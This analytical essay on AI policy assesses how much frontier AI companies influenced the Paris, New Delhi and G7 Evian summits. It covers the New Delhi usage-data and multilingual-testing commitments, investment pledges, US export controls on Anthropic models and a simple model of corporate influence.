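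No firm could easily have secured stronger language on risk, because the two governments that refused to sign had conflicting objections. Britain complained that the statement was unclear on global governance and didn't go far enough on national security, which is close to Anthropic's complaint. The United States wanted to talk about opportunities and thought European regulation could hold back innovation. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety". A stronger passage on risk might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would have made an American signature even less likely.

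### The two promises made in New Delhi

India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Thirteen companies signed, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is among the eleven.

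Under the first commitment, companies will publish statistics from anonymised and aggregated data about how people use their systems. For example, a company might report what share of its conversations in India concern software work, without revealing what any user wrote. Companies can release the data themselves or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*), and are to do so by the next summit, according to The Asia Group. The statistics are meant to give governments evidence about AI's effects on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation" (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*).

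The second commitment is to test systems better across languages and cultures. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one of the existing benchmarks. Translating an English test into those languages isn't enough, because a health test written for Western patients may leave out the questions that Indian patients ask about tuberculosis.

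The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary disclosure scheme that the OECD runs for the G7. Neither commitment includes a risk threshold or a condition for halting development.

The think tank IAPS, in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, called this "a retreat" from the Seoul commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit* reported that Cyrus Hodes, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the commitments but said they "do not yet address the hard questions". The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there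 were any commitments at all.

"Retreat" fairly describes the agenda, but the New Delhi commitments didn't cancel the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 to produce a safety framework. Testing in more languages can also improve safety, since a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili.

Some of the older ideas still appeared elsewhere at the summit. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, which, according to Brookings, covers dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments. Amodei had described Anthropic's policy in that "if-then" form at Bletchley. One of India's working groups also proposed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools for testing AI systems. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, notes that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it but the United States had not. So a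 scientific panel and a group of governments continued to raise these ideas in New Delhi, while the companies signed a text that omitted them.

### Where the usage-data promise came from

Anthropic can reasonably claim to have influenced the first commitment. Its Economic Index was a year old by then and already did most of what the commitment describes. The Index reports aggregated use, sorts it by economic activity, and separates cases where Claude helps with a task from those where it takes the task over. An India edition, which draws on a report covering about a million conversations from November 2025, puts India's share of Claude.ai use at 5.8 per cent.

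But Anthropic wasn't the only firm doing this. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a large study of ChatGPT conversations, which also used automated sorting to protect privacy and separated work from personal use. Microsoft had its AI Diffusion Report, which found that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of those in the Global South. Two Microsoft executives cited that finding during the summit in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026).

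It is unclear from the wording which of these India had in mind. According to The Asia Group, signatories agreed to develop richer measures of AI "diffusion" across the global economy. "Diffusion" appears in Microsoft's title, but it is also a standard term among economists, and India used it for a separate agreement at the same summit, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The emphasis on jobs and skills fits Anthropic's Index best, but it would also suit any government with a large workforce in software and call centres.

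Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, offers another origin for the summit's emphasis on usage data. Its *Building Momentum* says the emphasis reflects the organisation's own earlier recommendations on documenting the impact of AI models. Bhatia and colleagues similarly credit the language commitment to years of work by researchers, academics and civil society groups. People who have campaigned for something tend to credit themselves when it happens, so these claims need the same caution as a company's would.

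The most direct evidence of who wrote the commitments is CPPR's remark that the Indian government drew them up and the companies endorsed them. CPPR doesn't cite a draft or an official, and governments usually consult companies before announcing promises on their behalf. Still, this is more evidence than anyone has produced that Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft wrote the text.

The commitment also differs from Anthropic's request in Paris, which was for governments to use their "much greater resources" to measure AI's economic effects. In New Delhi, the companies took on the measuring themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft could keep the promise largely by carrying on as before, just as the firms with safety frameworks could with their Seoul promises. Amazon, Meta and the Indian start-ups would probably have to do more, so their reports in 2027 will be better evidence of whether the commitment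 changed anything.

Anthropic therefore got part of one of its three requests for the next summit, the one on economic disruption. The companies' promises didn't address the security risks. India did join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and other supplies that aims to counter China, which is close to what Anthropic wanted from democracies. But India signed that agreement with the US government on the sidelines, and Washington didn't need Anthropic's urging to compete with China.

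### What investment bought in India

New Delhi was also the summit where companies pledged the most money. The table shows the larger announcements, as Nolan and The Asia Group describe them, alongside The Asia Group's list of signatories.

| Company | Announcement | Named as a signatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | No |
| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | No |
| Microsoft | On pace for $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 | Yes |
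| Google | $15 billion AI hub, restated, and two new $30 million funds | Yes |
| OpenAI | First customer of a Tata data centre, starting at 100 megawatts | Yes |
| Anthropic | Bengaluru office and partnership with Infosys, no sum given | Yes |
| Sarvam AI | New models in 22 Indian languages, no sum given | Yes |

How much a company invested had no visible relation to the text. The two largest investors didn't sign, because they were building data centres rather than frontier models. Microsoft signed the same two promises as Sarvam. Neither promise helps a cloud company more than a small developer, and testing in Indian languages suits Sarvam best.

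The headline sums also overstate what the companies were offering India in exchange for a hearing. Microsoft's $50 billion covers many countries and, according to The Asia Group, consisted of commitments it had already made. Google had already announced its $15 billion too, and a government gains little by rewarding a company for money it has already promised.

Large firms did get access to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who chaired a roundtable for chief executives. CPPR notes that civil society groups had no forum at a comparable level. But Amodei, who had no sum to announce, stood in the same photograph with Modi as Altman and Hassabis. In New Delhi, size mostly helped firms gain customers, partners and data centre sites.

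India's market may have given the host more influence than the companies had. The Decoder reported that India was the second-largest market for both ChatGPT and Claude, and that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there. Firms that wanted to grow in India had good reason to sign what it proposed. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described the chief executives as "in dealmaking mode" and wrote that their speeches dwelt on India's potential. Amodei suggested that advanced AI might bring India economic growth of 25 per cent a year, though he admitted that the number might "sound absurd".

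They also talked about danger. Business Today (2026) reported that Amodei spoke of AI's risks as well as its promise. Hassabis said human-level AI could arrive within five years. Altman, whose company's safety brand is in dispute, made the most ambitious request for oversight in New Delhi. He called for an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, an idea OpenAI had first floated in 2023. The proposal made no progress. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

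### The lunch at Evian

France hosted again in June 2026, this time for the G7 summit at Evian. On the last day, leaders held a closed working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), this was the first time heads of AI companies had joined a working session of G7 leaders.

Amodei and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays CNBC's account. Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, on trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and on countering the use of AI in hacking and bioterrorism.

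According to OpenAI's own briefing, Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give countries a place to cooperate. This was a smaller request than the one he had made in New Delhi, because a discussion forum would not have inspectors.

The three proposals were similar. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the standards process as well, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. He also said that taking part could help countries keep their access to frontier models. The main difference was that Amodei attached a trade policy to his coalition, repeating what Anthropic had said in Paris about chips and democracies. The proposals don't divide by safety branding, because DeepMind's and OpenAI's were about as similar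 to each other as either was to Anthropic's.

Leaders were friendly but promised little, and the meeting produced no binding commitment. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to CNBC's sources. Lehane spoke of a "coalescing" around the idea, but he was not a neutral witness. President Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "it's both great and could be bad".

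The leaders' written conclusions do contain a phrase that resembles Altman's. Bitter quotes them as agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. If OpenAI had proposed this language weeks earlier, the phrase would show real influence. But officials normally negotiate such texts well before the leaders meet, so the lunch is an unlikely source, and OpenAI could have been echoing a draft. "Algorithmic systems" also covers far more than frontier models, so it is doubtful that the drafters had Altman's forum in mind.

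#### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, five days before the lunch, the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security, after reports that someone had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching off both models worldwide and was still negotiating with the Commerce Department on the Monday of the summit week.

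Amodei was therefore asking Washington to lead the world on AI while seeking permission to sell his company's best products. He had extensive access, including lunch with the president and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but it gave him no obvious leverage. Neither the quality of the models nor the company's reputation for caution had prevented the order, and no concession was reported from the lunch.

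This case counts against the seat-at-the-table claim, which is about influence over how governments treat the technology, because the government decided alone and Anthropic obeyed. Supporters of the claim could object, with some reason, that this is a poor test because no company should be able to persuade a government to drop a security order.

A better reply is that recent models had changed Washington's position. Axios noted that the Trump administration had long wanted light regulation, but that the progress of recent models had shifted its tone, and that Trump had recently signed an order on voluntary safety testing. If that's right, building a frontier model did affect policy by making the danger visible. But the developer didn't have to persuade anyone, and an equally capable model from xAI or Meta would presumably have caused the same alarm.

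The order also helped Mistral's case. In New Delhi, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned that every institution running on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Four months later, Washington showed the whole G7 that it had that control. Bitter writes that the suspension made dependence on the United States a leading concern in the discussions, and that the guest list, which included an AI company from every G7 member, already reflected that concern. Mistral had weaker models than Anthropic and no safety brand, but its commercial pitch now appealed to several governments.

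### After the lunch

President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to the leading American models. Bitter notes that by July there were reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme, which would be the closest thing to the coalition Amodei and Hassabis had proposed. No binding G7 agreement on frontier models appears to have followed by December 2026.

That autumn, the White House demanded to review OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before British testers saw them, and Britain nearly lost its early access as a result. Washington was certainly leading, but its actions looked more like control than coalition. If Amodei meant that allies should have dependable access to frontier models, they still did not have it.

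The remaining test is the Geneva summit in June 2027. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of delivering it. Federal departments are doing the planning with her, and no AI developer has an announced role in it. Organisers expect to spend nearly 6 million francs and will accept sponsorship, but sponsors may not influence the strategic direction, official agenda or political results.

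On paper, that rule closes the most obvious route from market size to influence, but companies can still offer advice. A Swiss minister has called for a multi-stakeholder process in AI governance (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026), and Gianotti's job includes bringing in prominent people from Switzerland and abroad.

Companies can also influence the summits indirectly. Partnership on AI planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and said it would track whether signatories keep the promises made at each summit. Its event in New Delhi had a keynote from Microsoft's Crampton, a panellist from Google DeepMind and closing remarks from the Frontier Model Forum. A proposal that reaches the Geneva summit this way would be very hard to trace to any one firm.

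### Whether governments changed or developers lost influence

Considerable evidence supports a rival interpretation, that the safety-branded developers were as persuasive as ever but the governments stopped listening to anyone about safety.

The change went well beyond the summits. Singh and colleagues point out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute days after the Paris summit, that the United States renamed its own institute and gave it a more commercial purpose in June 2025, and that the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the AI Act that November. Hosts also had their own reasons. India wanted AI that works in its languages and reaches its villages, and would have wanted this regardless of what Anthropic said.

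No rival developer won the argument that Anthropic lost. If Meta or Microsoft had displaced Anthropic, we would expect the New Delhi texts to contain something that they had wanted and Anthropic hadn't, but the usage-data promise suited all three companies. Altman's proposal for a nuclear-style agency failed, along with every other proposal that would have given an international body real powers.

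France is the best test of how much the host mattered, because it hosted both Paris and Evian under the same president, 16 months apart. The security risks of frontier models were a side issue in Paris, but at Evian they were one of the main subjects of the lunch, along with access to the models. A change of host can't explain the difference. Between the two meetings, the models had become more capable and the American government had become more worried about them. The meetings were also very different, since the G7 is a small group without China and was a far more receptive audience for Amodei's case for a democratic coalition.

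So the rival reading is largely right about why safety lost ground, but it does less for the seat-at-the-table claim than it seems to. Suppose that a firm's imprint $I$ depends on its position at the frontier, $F$, and on governments' interest in severe risks, $G$. If the two simply add up,

$$I=F+G$$

then a firm with a stronger position should keep a good part of its imprint when interest falls. If they multiply,

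$$I=F\times G$$

then the imprint vanishes once interest reaches zero, however good the firm's models are. To use made-up scores, take $F=3$ and $G=3$ at Seoul, and $F=4$ and $G=0$ in New Delhi. Adding gives a fall from 6 to 4, and multiplying gives a fall from 9 to 0. The New Delhi commitments, with nothing in them on severe risk, look much more like the second case.

A third possibility is that $F$ never mattered and the texts followed $G$. The New Delhi result doesn't rule this out, because this explanation also predicts zero. Evian might have ruled it out, since interest had recovered by then and each firm could put its own proposal to the leaders. But Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI asked for similar things, and the White House had been building American-led technology alliances since at least February. A coalition on those lines would have pleased all three companies without showing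 that any of them had caused it.
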